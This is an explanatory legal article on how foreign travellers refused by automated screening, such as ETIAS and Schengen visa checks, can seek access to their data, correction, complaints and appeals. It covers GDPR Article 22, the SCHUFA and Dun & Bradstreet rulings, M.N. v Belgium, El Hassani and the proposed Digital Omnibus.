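# How foreigners can challenge another state's automated decisions about them

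## How governments screen foreigners by computer, and what an appeal is

Most states require some foreigners to ask permission before they travel. Applicants seek a visa from a consulate or, if their nationality exempts them from visas, fill in an online form for a travel authorisation, which is a lighter check. Officials have long compared applicants with lists of banned and wanted people. Governments now also use software that flags applicants who share traits, such as age, nationality and occupation, with groups of travellers the government considers risky. Most applicants live outside the deciding state, and they cannot vote there. Their chance of reversing a refusal depends on data protection law, administrative law and human rights treaties, each with its own conditions for bringing a challenge.

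Liz Benítez, an invented applicant, is a 24-year-old cook in Asunción who wants to spend two weeks with a cousin in Madrid. Paraguayans need no visa for short visits to the Schengen Area, the European countries that have abolished checks at their common borders, so she applies online for a travel authorisation. A few days later she receives an email refusing it on the ground that she is an illegal immigration risk. The box for further explanation repeats this in other words. She has never been to Europe or overstayed anywhere. To reply usefully, she would have to find out whether software flagged her and, if so, whether it matched her with a record about a particular person or with a statistical pattern. She would then need to know which authority entered the record and whether it is about her, or which of her traits fitted the pattern. In either case, she would want to know what the official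 who signed the refusal looked at before signing.

The official who tells a foreigner about an automated decision may be unable to explain it. *The Future of the European Security Architecture* (Brouwer, Guild and colleagues, 2023) begins with an example, modelled on an American case, in which the US embassy cancels a traveller's authorisation three days before his flight. The consular officer tells him that "the algorithm" found a security threat, but she does not know what triggered it. She guesses that it was people he has met or places he has been, and asks for fifteen years of travel history.

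### From application to notice

The EU's scheme for visitors like Benítez is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Karaiskou and Vavoula, sets out its steps, which are a usable model of computer screening in general.

The applicant first supplies her name, nationality, passport details, education and occupation group, along with any criminal convictions and any earlier order to leave a country. Software then compares these details with records of known persons in the EU's own databases, in those of the police agencies Europol and Interpol, and on an ETIAS watchlist. This step is called data matching. The software also compares her details with risk profiles, which the ETIAS rules call "screening rules". A match in either comparison is a hit. If there is no hit, the system issues the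 authorisation with no human involvement. If there is one, staff of the ETIAS Central Unit, which belongs to the EU border agency Frontex, verify it and pass the file to a national unit, usually that of the country that supplied the data behind the hit. A national officer then decides, sometimes after asking for documents or an interview, and the applicant receives a notice by email. The process for Schengen visas is much the same, except that every file goes to a human officer, whether or not there is a hit.

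Because of the rule about which country decides, a state Benítez never meant to visit may refuse her. She must then appeal there, under its procedure.

Data matching searches for people whom some authority already has on file, while a risk profile is used to pick out people the authorities don't yet know. Karaiskou and Vavoula give the example of a group of visa-exempt travellers, defined by age, sex and nationality, and the share of them that border guards turned back in past years. A profile built on that figure treats the next applicant from the group as equally likely to be turned back. The figure is a correlation, and it doesn't show why border guards turned back the earlier travellers or whether the same reason applies to the new applicant.

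### Four kinds of error

The file may contain a wrong record. Benítez may have mistyped something herself, an ordinary risk when applicants enter their own data. Officials make mistakes too: the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found misspelt names, wrong nationalities and unreliable birth dates in both the EU's visa database and the Schengen Information System, the shared database of alerts that includes entry bans. In Eurodac, the fingerprint database for asylum seekers, staff cannot change a registration number, so when they make a mistake they register the person again. This leaves two records, one of which will produce a false hit. Other records name the right person but should not exist. Karaiskou and Vavoula point to alerts that some member states entered in bulk after terrorist attacks, and to Interpol notices that certain governments have used to pursue political opponents abroad.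 In all these cases, the applicant has to object to the authority that made the entry, on the ground that it is false or unlawful.

A correct record may also be matched to the wrong person. ETIAS collects no fingerprints or photographs from applicants, so comparisons rely on names, dates and document numbers. A common surname and an approximate birth date can link a stranger's entry ban to Benítez. She then has to prove that she is not the person in the record, rather than that the record is wrong, and to do that she must first know that the hit came from a record.

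When a screening rule is bad, every fact on file may still be true. If a profile flags a 24-year-old cook living in Asunción for her age, job and home city, correcting her data would change nothing. Her objection is that the profile is statistically weak or discriminatory, and the evidence for that concerns thousands of other travellers whose cases she cannot see. New Zealand's government dropped a risk-scoring tool for deportations in 2018 after evidence emerged that it was targeting Indian students, which no single student could have shown from his own file. Profiles can also reinforce themselves. The European Commission defines ETIAS risks partly from abnormal rates of refusal, so a rule that leads officers to refuse more people from one group may help produce the figures that justify keeping it.

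The last error is careless review. The ETIAS rules forbid automatic refusals based on a profile and require the national officer to assess each person individually. Karaiskou and Vavoula object that the rules do not require the officer to consider the facts of the case in that assessment, and they cite experiments in which people accepted automated advice that suited their prejudices and disregarded evidence against it. In the volume by Brouwer and colleagues, Amanda Musco Eklund and Magdalena Brewczyńska go further and call the automated filter a de facto decision, since only the people it picks out face additional checks. The filter does seem to decide who bears the burden of those checks, but it less clearly decides the outcome, because an attentive officer can still clear the applicant. Benítez would need to establish that the officer was not attentive, for instance by showing that nobody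 weighed her steady job or her return ticket.

How much a person may learn about a profile is contested. Governments keep the criteria secret because applicants who knew them could shape their answers to fit. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about the screening of airline passenger records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that she can decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. Once a case reaches a court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, and so must the person concerned, except where state security is at stake. Material under this exception is called closed evidence, which the reviewer sees but the person affected does not. Brouwer welcomes the ruling but asks how a traveller can judge her chances,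 or suspect discrimination, before she has seen any criteria.

### Four kinds of remedy

People use "appeal" for several procedures that differ in who decides and in what can change.

A request to correct data goes to the authority that holds it. EU law gives foreigners the right to obtain a copy of what an authority has stored about them and to have errors corrected or unlawful entries deleted. Under the ETIAS rules, the Central Unit or the national unit must answer within 30 days and give written reasons if it refuses a correction. A correction can fix a wrong record but does not overturn the original refusal, so Benítez would still have to apply again or contest the decision itself. Few people have used these rights. Between September 2011 and December 2015, foreigners made only a few dozen requests to see their data in the EU's visa database, and fewer still to correct it. This is partly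 because the database was still spreading to consulates, but Karaiskou and Vavoula find the same pattern in older systems. They suggest that applicants do not know their rights or fear harming a later application. The Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed roughly 570 visa applicants, and 11 percent said the application form had told them how officials would process their data.

A foreigner can complain to a regulator, either an independent data protection authority or, where an EU agency handled the data, the European Data Protection Supervisor. The regulator examines whether the data was collected and used lawfully. A complaint may help challenge a bad rule because the regulator can inspect the system from the inside, but the regulator does not decide who may travel.

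In an administrative appeal, a foreigner asks a higher body within the executive to reconsider the decision. National law determines whether such an appeal exists and how far the body may reassess the facts, so in the EU both vary with the country that issued the refusal. Where the body can fully reconsider the case, an administrative appeal is the natural remedy for careless review.

In judicial review, a court examines whether the decision was lawful. It may find that the reasons were inadequate, or that the officer ignored something the law required them to consider. If so, the authority must usually decide again, and it may well refuse again.

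### Standing, jurisdiction and the Belgian visa case

Before a court considers any of this, the applicant must establish standing and jurisdiction. Standing is the legal right to bring a case before a court, and it normally requires that the decision affect the person who complains. Benítez clearly has standing to challenge her own refusal in most systems that allow an appeal. Standing is harder to establish in a policy challenge, a lawsuit against the general rule or system, because she may be unable to show that anyone applied the profile to her. Jurisdiction can mean a court's power to hear a case, but in human rights treaties it means the link between a state and a person that obliges the state to respect that person's treaty rights.

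Both obstacles appear in *M.N. and Others v Belgium*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2020. The case involved no computer screening, but it is the leading authority on what the court's treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, offers someone who applies for a visa from abroad. In August 2016 a Syrian couple from Aleppo went to the Belgian embassy in Beirut and applied for visas for themselves and their two children. They said they intended to claim asylum in Belgium. The Aliens Office in Brussels refused because, in its view, short-stay visas were not for people who intended to settle.

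The family then won repeatedly in court. On 7 October the Aliens Appeals Board, the Belgian court for such cases, suspended the refusal and ordered a new decision within 48 hours that took account of the danger in Syria. The Aliens Office refused again for the same reasons. The Board suspended that refusal and a third one, and on 20 October it ordered the state to issue visas or travel passes. The Brussels Court of Appeal backed the order in December with a penalty of 1,000 euros per day for each applicant, but Belgium still did not issue the visas or passes.

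The family in Belgium had obtained a suspension of the first refusal but had not brought the separate action needed to annul it. In March 2017 the Board held that the first refusal had therefore become final and that the family no longer had standing to challenge the later ones. As a result, the orders in their favour lapsed.

The family argued before the European Court of Human Rights that Belgium, by refusing the visas, had left them exposed to inhuman treatment in Aleppo and had denied them an effective remedy. A Grand Chamber of seventeen judges declared the case inadmissible by a majority, so it never ruled on whether the refusals were right. The court accepted that Belgium had exercised a public power in deciding on the visas, but held that this did not bring the family within Belgium's jurisdiction. They were not Belgian nationals, had never been on Belgian territory and claimed no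 existing family or private life there. Embassy staff had never had physical control over them, since they had come and gone freely. Suing in Belgium did not create jurisdiction either. The judges reasoned that if a lawsuit or a visa application were enough, anyone in the world could choose to bring the treaty into play, and states might come under an unlimited duty to let people in.

The family also complained that Belgium had defied its own courts. The judges did not decide whether Belgium had jurisdiction over the proceedings on its soil, because the Convention's right to a fair hearing does not cover decisions on the entry, stay or removal of foreigners. Both holdings stand, and the European Court of Human Rights' *The Court's case-law on immigration matters* (2026) restates them. The EU Migration Law Blog's *Adjudicating old questions in refugee law* described the decision as part of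 a restrictive trend in the court's migration rulings.

The judges distinguished cases in which the applicant already has a family or private life that the state has a duty to protect, so a woman in Asunción with a husband in Madrid has a stronger claim than one with a cousin there. Surveillance law may offer another, more speculative basis for a claim. *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023, published in the legal database BAILII) concerned two people outside Britain who complained that British intelligence agencies might have intercepted their communications. The court rejected the British government's argument that any harm to their privacy arose where they themselves were. It held that the interference took place where the agencies searched and examined the messages, just as a search of someone's house takes place at the house even if the owner is abroad.

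Benítez could try to rely on that reasoning. The software that compared her with police records and profiles ran in Europe, and she might complain about that use of her data separately from the refusal. *M.N.* does not rule this out, because the Syrian family complained of the danger they faced outside Belgium. But *Wieder* was about secret interception, whereas she gave her details voluntarily in order to apply. Even if she won, the ruling would concern her privacy, and she would still have no authorisation.

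For most applicants abroad, the law of the deciding state therefore matters more than the Convention. EU law is more generous, because Article 47 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights lets people go to court, wherever they live, if an authority has violated their rights under EU law. American judges mostly decline to review a consul's refusal of a visa. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a state owes outsiders an appeal. How useful any such procedure is to Benítez depends on who may complain and to whom, what they know about the decision, and what effect the complaint has. The Syrian family could complain to a real court and knew the reasons for the refusal, but the orders they won still did not get them a visa. For Benítez, an effective remedy would be a review that can examine the decision and change it, and that she can use in practice from Asunción.

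## GDPR Article 22 and the applicant outside the EU

Article 47 of the Charter lets Benítez go to court only if an authority has violated a right she holds under EU law. The right that best fits her complaint is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions made about people by computer without human involvement. How much it helps her depends largely on whether a refusal still counts as such a decision when an official signed it after a hit.

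### What Article 22 forbids and permits

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats the clause as a prohibition that binds the authority whether or not anyone objects, although the wording suggests that a person has to object first.

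A refused traveller easily meets the condition about effects. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), issued by the EU's national data protection regulators as the Article 29 Working Party, give refused admission to a country as an example of a legal effect. *Data Protection and Machine-Learning-Supported Decision-Making at the EU Border* (Pesch, Dimitrova and Boehm, 2022) relies on that example in its study of ETIAS. The condition that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing is harder to meet. According to the guidelines, an authority cannot escape Article 22 by having someone routinely apply automatic profiles without influencing the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

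Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Only the last matters much at a border, because an applicant has no contract with the immigration authority, and her consent is hardly free when she cannot travel without giving it. A law that authorises automated decisions must also include suitable measures to protect the people affected. ETIAS already uses this exception in the applicant's favour when it issues authorisations automatically.

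Under Article 22(3), a person subject to an automated decision based on contract or consent can at least demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(3) does not mention decisions authorised by law, the category that covers foreigners. The Court of Justice has largely closed this gap by interpreting the GDPR's preamble as requiring the same three safeguards for those decisions.

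Under Article 22(4), an automated decision may use sensitive data, such as data revealing ethnic origin, religion or health, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Nationality, age and occupation are not listed as sensitive. But in 2022 the Court held, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that data also count as sensitive if a sensitive trait can be deduced from them. Benítez could argue that nationality combined with home city reveals ethnic origin, although no ruling has yet applied that reasoning to a border profile.

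### Why the GDPR covers a woman in Asunción

Article 3(1) applies the GDPR to any processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. The establishment must belong to the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, or to a processor working for it. It does not matter what nationality the person whose data is processed has, or where they live. Karaiskou and Vavoula conclude that the GDPR therefore protects people who apply for visas or travel authorisations from their own countries. Article 3(3) also extends the GDPR to places abroad where a member state's law applies under international law, such as a consulate in Asunción.

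The Syrian family in *M.N.* lost because the European Court of Human Rights required a link between them and Belgium and found none. The GDPR requires a link only between the EU and the authority that handles the data, so a person with no tie to Europe has the same data rights against a Spanish authority as a resident of Madrid does.

Two related laws cover authorities outside the GDPR's scope. Regulation 2018/1725 binds the EU's own institutions and agencies, including Frontex, and its Article 24 largely repeats Article 22. Directive 2016/680 governs police forces and other bodies when they prevent or prosecute crime. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect the person, unless a law authorises them. The only safeguard it specifically requires is human intervention. It also forbids profiling that leads to discrimination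 based on sensitive data. Pesch, Dimitrova and Boehm point out that the directive requires less transparency than the GDPR, which is a problem where it is unclear which of the two applies.

All three laws may govern parts of a single refusal. A police force may have put a name on a watchlist under the directive, Frontex staff may have verified the hit under Regulation 2018/1725, and a national officer may have refused the application under the GDPR. Benítez, who sees only the refusal, would have to work out who made the mistake.

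### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank refused a loan to a customer, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ sued the regulator. The court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

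In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled (in case C-634/21) that a credit score produced by the German agency SCHUFA could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Wiesbaden court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. They were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, the customer could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have taken no decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

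### Is a hit at the border a decision?

Benítez's file also passes between separate bodies. Frontex's Central Unit writes the screening rules, but a national officer signs the refusal. If that officer knows only that a rule flagged her, she faces the gap that worried the judges, because the officer cannot explain the flag and the Central Unit, which could, did not make the refusal. This supports Musco Eklund and Brewczyńska's description of the filter as a de facto decision. On their view, the officer's later signature matters as little as the bank's.

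The main counterargument is that the ETIAS rules require an individual assessment after a profile hit, whereas no law required the bank to reconsider a low score. The Court of Justice has also accepted human review as the answer to unreliable profiling in travel cases. In its 2017 opinion on a planned agreement with Canada on passenger records, and in *Ligue des droits humains*, it required an individual check by non-automated means before the authorities take any measure against a passenger. Neither case concerned Article 22, but it would be odd for the judges to require human review of a hit and then treat every reviewed hit as a solely automated decision.

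The answer probably depends on what officers do in practice. The finding that banks refuse "in almost all cases" described how banks behaved, and a court could make the same finding about a national unit. If officers refused 98 percent of the people a certain rule flagged, their legal duty to assess each person would not show that they had done so. If they refused 20 percent, the hit would seem to be a reason for a closer look, as the legislation describes. A regulator could demand these figures.

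Some data matches leave the officer even less discretion. Once staff confirm that an applicant is the subject of certain alerts in the Schengen Information System, such as an entry ban, the ETIAS rules oblige the national unit to refuse her. A government would reply that the decisive judgment was human, because an official imposed the ban. This reply is strong when the ban is genuine and concerns the right person. It is weaker when a member state entered alerts in bulk, as Karaiskou and Vavoula describe, because it may be hard to find anyone who considered the individual.

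Winning this argument would not by itself entitle Benítez to travel. The authority could invoke a law that permits the automated decision, and the dispute would then be about whether that law contains adequate safeguards. She would gain the right to human intervention, to contest the decision and, under Article 15 of the GDPR, to an explanation of it.

### Do officials overrule the computer?

The legal value of human review depends on what reviewers do with automated advice. Psychologists began studying how people use such advice in aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who monitored a simulated flight with a fairly reliable automated aid performed worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong instructions even when accurate instruments contradicted it. The researchers called this automation bias.

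*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (2022), by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants decided on teachers' contracts. They received a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. The 605 participants in the first experiment followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this and found that people were more inclined to follow a prediction that fitted group stereotypes, whichever source it came from. The third tested 1,345 civil servants and did not find this stereotype effect. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm to select families for fraud checks, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal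 had made officials more alert. Of the three groups, the civil servants most resemble visa officers, and their results give the least support to the claim that officials simply obey machines.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Participants followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination. In interviews, they said that they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system. Border officers also work for an institution that treats some mistakes as much worse than others, and they hear more often about travellers who overstay than about those they wrongly refused.

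The way an authority organises the review also affects the result. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. An immigration office that makes its staff write a justification each time they clear a flagged applicant may therefore discourage the review that the law requires. However, labelling data is very different from judging a traveller, and in all these experiments a wrong answer had no consequences for a real applicant.

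Figures from real offices are scarcer. From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they received. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. Evidence of this kind could bring a system within the SCHUFA ruling, although a low rate does not prove careless review, since the software may have been right or the clerks may have had no other information. A foreign applicant would need equivalent evidence about the office that refused her.

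### The explanation owed

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their data and, where Article 22 applies, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, clarified what this means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit company to explain the assessment, and a federal court agreed that its information was inadequate. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that judgment, declined to do so because it thought the company had already done enough. The customer had to go to court again, in an echo of the Syrian family's problem in *M.N.*

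The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the outcome.

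For Benítez, that would mean learning, for example, that the system would not have flagged her if she had been 35 or had lived in another city. She could then tell that she was flagged for matching a profile rather than because of a record, and could begin to argue discrimination. The usual objection is that applicants would change their answers to avoid being flagged. That objection is weak for age and nationality, which are in the passport, but stronger for occupation and education, which applicants report themselves.

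The credit company had relied on trade secrets, and Austrian law generally denied access where disclosure would endanger them. The Court rejected such a fixed rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. An immigration authority would be more likely to invoke public security, and the ruling does not settle how much the authority may withhold on that ground. The procedure could still serve as a model, since a regulator could inspect a screening rule in confidence and check whether the applicant received an accurate explanation. The EU's 2024 AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which can apply even when a decision is not solely automated.

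### Complaints, lawsuits and associations

Anyone who thinks an authority has broken the GDPR may complain free of charge to a data protection regulator under Article 77. In practice, Benítez would go to the regulator of the country that refused her, because each regulator supervises the public authorities of its own state. If the regulator rejects her complaint or does not update her within three months, she can take it to court under Article 78. In a second SCHUFA judgment, issued the same day as the ruling on credit scores, the Court of Justice held that judges must review the regulator's decision in full, including the facts. In 2024 the Court held that a regulator has discretion not to impose a fine or any other corrective measure for a breach if none is needed to restore compliance.

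Article 79 allows a person to sue the authority directly, and the Court has held that she may do so while a complaint is pending. The GDPR normally lets people sue in the EU country where they live, but not when the defendant is a public authority exercising its powers. Benítez would in any case have to sue in the country that refused her, probably with a local lawyer and in a language she may not speak. Karaiskou and Vavoula add that she would usually need to request access to her data or a correction first, either because the law requires it or because she would otherwise have no basis for her argument. Against Frontex, she would complain to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which must report back within three months, and could then go to the EU courts in Luxembourg.

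Article 80 offers a way around some of these obstacles. A person may authorise a non-profit organisation active in data protection to complain and sue on her behalf, so Benítez could sign a mandate in Asunción and leave the proceedings to a group in Madrid or Vienna. Member states may also allow such organisations to act without a mandate. In a 2022 case that German consumer groups had brought against Meta, the Court of Justice held that an association acting without a mandate need not identify a particular victim beforehand. This helps groups challenge risk profiles, because the people a profile flags rarely know it exists. Not every member state has allowed such actions, so whether a group can challenge a national unit's practice without a mandate depends on the country.

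A regulator can order an authority to answer an access request, correct data or stop using a system. A court can also award compensation if the claimant proves actual damage, which need not be serious. A finding that the profile was unlawful would mainly help Benítez in a separate appeal against the refusal, provided the deadline for that appeal had not passed while the regulator investigated.

Article 23 allows EU or national law to restrict several of these rights, including access, correction, explanation and even Article 22 itself, to protect interests such as national security, public security and the prevention of crime. The restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate, and the law must specify its scope and safeguards. For example, the revised rules of the EU's visa database let authorities withhold data in the reasoned opinions that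 officials write while checking a hit, and sometimes the grounds for withholding it. The authority must record its grounds for the regulator, and the applicant can then exercise her rights only through that regulator. Article 23 does not extend to Articles 77 to 80, so the applicant keeps her right to complain or sue, though she may have to do so without knowing what the file contains.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

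In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several EU digital laws. Article 22 would no longer begin with a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It would instead list when an authority or company may take such decisions, keeping the grounds of contract, consent and authorisation by law. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described this as a move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warned that the looser contract test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

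This change would matter less for foreign applicants than critics suggest. Border authorities rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, which the proposal largely preserves. An automated decision outside the listed circumstances would remain unlawful. Britain has gone further and replaced the Article 22 it inherited from the EU with more permissive rules.

A less prominent part of the package could affect Benítez more. The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a German patient could demand a free copy of his dental records without giving a reason, even if he wanted them for a claim against the dentist. An applicant who asks for her file to contest a refusal is in much the same position, and under the new wording an authority might call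 her request an abuse.

Member states resisted parts of the package early. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text circulating among governments appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council, which represents those governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* summarises the position's main points, including the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention automated decisions.

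Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position. The privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules for its *Ranking* of Parliament's members. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October. On 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of a split in the centre-right European People's Party, its largest group. The 2018 text of Article 22 therefore remains in force.

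## Appealing a refused Schengen visa

The GDPR lets a traveller complain about how an authority used her data. To challenge a visa refusal, she needs the Visa Code, the 2009 EU regulation that sets common rules for visits of up to 90 days. Benítez cannot use it because Paraguayans need no visa. A Bolivian cook who also had a cousin in Madrid would need one, and would have to apply to a Spanish consulate, pay 90 euros and give her fingerprints. If the consulate refused, she could appeal.

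### What the Visa Code and the Charter promise

A consulate may refuse a visa only on the grounds listed in Article 32(1) of the Visa Code, and it must give its reasons on a standard form (Article 32(2)). Article 32(3) gives every refused applicant the right to appeal. Applicants must appeal against the state that took the final decision, under that state's law, and the state must tell them how. The Code does not specify who hears the appeal, how long it may take or what it may cost.

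The Court of Justice held in *Koushkaki* (2013) that states cannot add to the closed list of grounds for refusing a visa, but it left them wide discretion over the facts. The case concerned an Iranian whom Germany had refused because it doubted that he would go home. A consulate may refuse a visa if it has reasonable doubts about an applicant's intention to leave. In assessing that intention, it considers the general situation in her country as well as her family, income and earlier trips.

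Article 47 of the Charter gives people the right to go to court wherever they live. It binds member states when they apply EU law, as a consulate does when it refuses a Schengen visa under the Visa Code. The Bolivian cook therefore has a right against Spain that the Syrian family in *M.N.* did not have against Belgium under the European Convention.

This protection applies only where EU law does. In *X and X* (2017), another Syrian family from Aleppo had applied in Beirut for Belgian visas to claim asylum on arrival. The Court of Justice held that people who intend to stay longer than 90 days are not applying for a Schengen visa, whatever form they fill in. Belgian law alone governed the family's application, so the Charter did not apply.

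### El Hassani and the right to a court

Soufiane El Hassani, a Moroccan, applied to the Polish consul in Rabat for a visa to visit his wife and son, who are Polish citizens. The consul refused. El Hassani could only ask the same consul to reconsider, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Poland / Supreme Administrative Court / II OSK 1346/16*, and the consul refused again. Lawyers from the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish civil liberties group that describes the case in *Refusal of visa vs. right to court*, then helped him complain to an administrative court in Warsaw. The court rejected the complaint because Polish law gave it no power to review a consul's refusal of a Schengen visa.

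Poland's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allowed Poland to bar court appeals against visa refusals by its consuls. In December 2017 the Court of Justice ruled (case C-403/16) that member states may design the appeal procedure themselves, within two limits. Under the principle of equivalence, they may not treat claims under EU law worse than similar claims under their own law. Under the principle of effectiveness, their rules may not make the right to appeal practically impossible or excessively difficult to use. A state may require applicants to appeal to officials first, but they must be able at some stage to take the case to an independent court that can consider all the relevant issues.

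The European Commission has argued that visa applicants have a right to non-arbitrary treatment of their application. It was answering the objection that a refusal violates no right a court could protect, because nobody has a right to a visa. A right to non-arbitrary treatment is a more modest claim than a right to a visa and easier to defend, and a court can enforce it without deciding who should travel.

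The Supreme Administrative Court then set aside Poland's bar on court appeals and revoked the lower court's decision, the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights reported. This gave El Hassani a hearing but not a visa. In September 2018, the Warsaw court held that it could not assess a refusal from the standard form and that the consul must justify the final decision, according to the European Database of Asylum Law's *CJEU* entry on the case.

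The Commission also took Slovakia to the Court of Justice, because Slovakia's replies to warnings in 2013, 2015 and 2018 had not satisfied it (*Commission takes Slovakia to the court*). In October 2024, nearly seven years after *El Hassani*, it decided to refer Estonia as well, according to Agence Europe's *Commission refers Estonia to EU Court of Justice* (2024). Estonia let applicants object twice, first to the border guard or the embassy and then to a ministry, but not appeal to a judge. *Estonia permits Schengen visa refusals to be challenged in court*, a report by the immigration agency A to Z Serwis Plus, describes an amendment that would add an appeal to an administrative court after those two stages.

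### Appealing in a country one never meant to visit

Schengen states represent each other in places where one of them has no consulate, so the state that refuses a visa is not always the one the applicant wants to visit. An expert opinion by the Migration Law Clinic in Amsterdam (2018) concerned people who had applied to visit the Netherlands and whose applications were handled and refused by Switzerland. They appealed in both countries. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court declared their appeal inadmissible because they had not paid the court fees. It also stressed that Article 47 of the Charter did not bind it, since Switzerland belongs to the Schengen Area but not to the EU. The agreement between the two governments, which determined where the applicants had to sue, was not public.

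In July 2019 the Court of Justice held in *Vethanayagam* that an appeal in such a case must be brought in the state that made the decision, and that the host cannot appeal in her own name under the Visa Code. This is a loss for applicants, because the host often speaks the language, can find a lawyer and has the most reason to persist. The Bolivian cook's cousin could pay for an appeal in Madrid and gather the documents, but the appeal would have to be in the cook's name.

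### When another state objects

A state may also refuse a visa because another Schengen state objects to the applicant. Under Article 22 of the Visa Code, a state may require others to consult it before they issue visas to people of certain nationalities or categories. Once consulted, it has seven calendar days to object, and silence counts as consent. The leading judgment on such objections is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), usually known by the applicants' initials, R.N.N.S. and K.A.

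R.N.N.S., an Egyptian living in Egypt, applied in June 2017 for a visa to visit the parents of the Dutch woman he was about to marry. The Dutch foreign minister refused it twelve days later because Hungary had objected. The refusal form had a single box covering threats to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations. The official ticked it without naming Hungary or saying which kind of threat applied. R.N.N.S. did not learn which country had objected until after he sued in the Netherlands. He then wrote to Hungarian embassies and consulates in several countries, but none of them told him the reason or which Hungarian authority had objected.

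K.A., a Syrian living in Saudi Arabia, wanted to visit her children in the Netherlands. She correctly guessed that Germany had objected to her visa. When she asked the minister to find out why, he replied that the Code did not require him to ask Germany or to tell her. The Visa Information System (VIS), the database in which Schengen states store visa applications, contained no alert against either applicant, so they had no record to correct. The minister also argued that a Dutch court could not examine another state's objection.

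The Court of Justice held that the refusing state must disclose four things in the remarks section of the form:

- which state objected;
- the specific ground for the objection;
- where appropriate, the essence of the reasons behind it;
- the authority the applicant can contact to learn what remedies exist in the objecting state.

The minister largely won on the last point. Dutch judges may check that the consultation followed the rules, that the applicant is the person Hungary meant, and that the minister gave proper reasons. They may not decide whether Hungary was right, because that is a matter for Hungarian courts. An applicant whom officials have confused with someone else can therefore win in the Netherlands, but one whose Hungarian file is wrong has to bring a second case in Hungary and persuade a court there to order a correction.

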